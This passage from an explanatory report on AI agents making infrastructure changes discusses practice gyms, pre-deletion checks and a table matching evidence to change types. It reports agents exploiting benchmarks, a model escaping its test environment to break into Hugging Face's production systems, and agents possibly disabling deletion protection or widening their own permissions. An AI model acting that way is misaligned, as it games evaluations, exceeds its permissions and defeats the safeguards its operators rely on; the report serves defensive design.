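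Having an agent practise in an emulated gym and write a program is better than letting it improvise in production, because the team can review the program and the agent makes its early mistakes elsewhere. A gym could also supply thousands of deletions, which a real account never will. But the resulting record would only measure how well the agent deletes things in the gym, where it also learns the emulator's mistakes. LocalStack covers only 95 of AWS's roughly 240 services, so somebody would have to build emulators for the rest before an agent could practise with them.

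Scoring an agent's practice adds another danger, because the agent may learn to exploit the gym, like the agent that learned to satisfy the key-value benchmark. Bhatnagar and colleagues want a gym free of cost and risk, but the Claude runs that reached real organisations came from a practice environment that was supposed to be isolated. So did a breach in July 2026, when an OpenAI model under evaluation was looking for the benchmark's answers. It used an unknown flaw in its test environment to reach the internet and break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Krentsel and colleagues argue that blocking outgoing connections and keeping production credentials out of reach would have contained these incidents. A team therefore has to test the gym's isolation before it rehearses an agent's deletions there.

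### Could agents become safer than people?

An agent could run fifty read-only checks before every deletion, which an engineer wouldn't do. In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, a few such checks would have revealed most of what people didn't know. Chen and colleagues come close to this view when they call for operations without human intervention, and they note that even a person's repair plan may fail. Astra's result on the scope test suggests that some dangerous behaviors can disappear from one model to the next.

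More checks help only if they test the right thing. An agent that has the wrong identifier for a disk can run fifty checks on the wrong disk and get consistent results. The agents that installed research software often failed in a similar way, by testing the wrong thing.

Showing that agents are safer would require comparing the harm per change when agents and engineers make the same kinds of changes with the same safeguards. Companies would have to record accidents caused by people as carefully as those caused by agents, and they have little reason to publish either. Until such a comparison exists, a company that lets agents work unattended because it believes they are safer is testing that belief on its customers.

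### Evidence for each kind of change

Yang and colleagues distinguish assistants that help a human operator, semi-autonomous agents that reason through several steps, and fully autonomous agents, which they consider a distant goal. They would let agents handle routine tasks alone and call in a person when the stakes are high or the agent is stuck. A school applying this could sort its changes by whether it can undo them and how much they affect.

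| Change | Example at the school | Evidence for letting an agent act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only | List the computers that use the database | A test showing that the provider rejects any change made with the agent's credentials |
| Can be undone, small reach | Restart one of ten web servers | A tested undo, a health check that would show the harm, and a few hundred clean changes of the same kind |
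| Can be undone, wide reach | Change the routes between all the school's networks | The same, plus a rehearsal on a copy of the network, and an undo that works while the network is down |
| Permanent, small reach | Delete a spare server's disk | A waiting period that the provider enforces, and a separate check of what uses the disk |
| Permanent, wide reach | Replace the enrolment database | No record the school could collect would be long enough, so a person applies it after testing a restore from a copy that the agent can't delete |

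A few hundred restarts without a failure would put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate, which is enough when a mistake removes a tenth of the site's capacity for a few minutes. For route changes, rolling back needs its own test, because Facebook's engineers knew what to reverse but couldn't reach the equipment.

Moving a change up the table is usually easier than collecting more evidence. If the provider keeps every deleted disk for 48 hours, the school can undo an agent's mistaken deletion as long as someone notices it in that time. This requires two days of storage for each disk, whereas collecting enough evidence would take centuries of deletions without a mistake.

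The agent also must not be able to move changes down the table by removing safeguards. Turning off deletion protection takes one request, has no effect that students can see, and is easy to reverse, so a rule that judged each change separately would let an agent do it alone. The agent's next request could then delete the database. The school should therefore treat any change to its backups, deletion protection or the agent's own permissions as permanent and wide, and keep the credentials for those changes where the agent can't find them.
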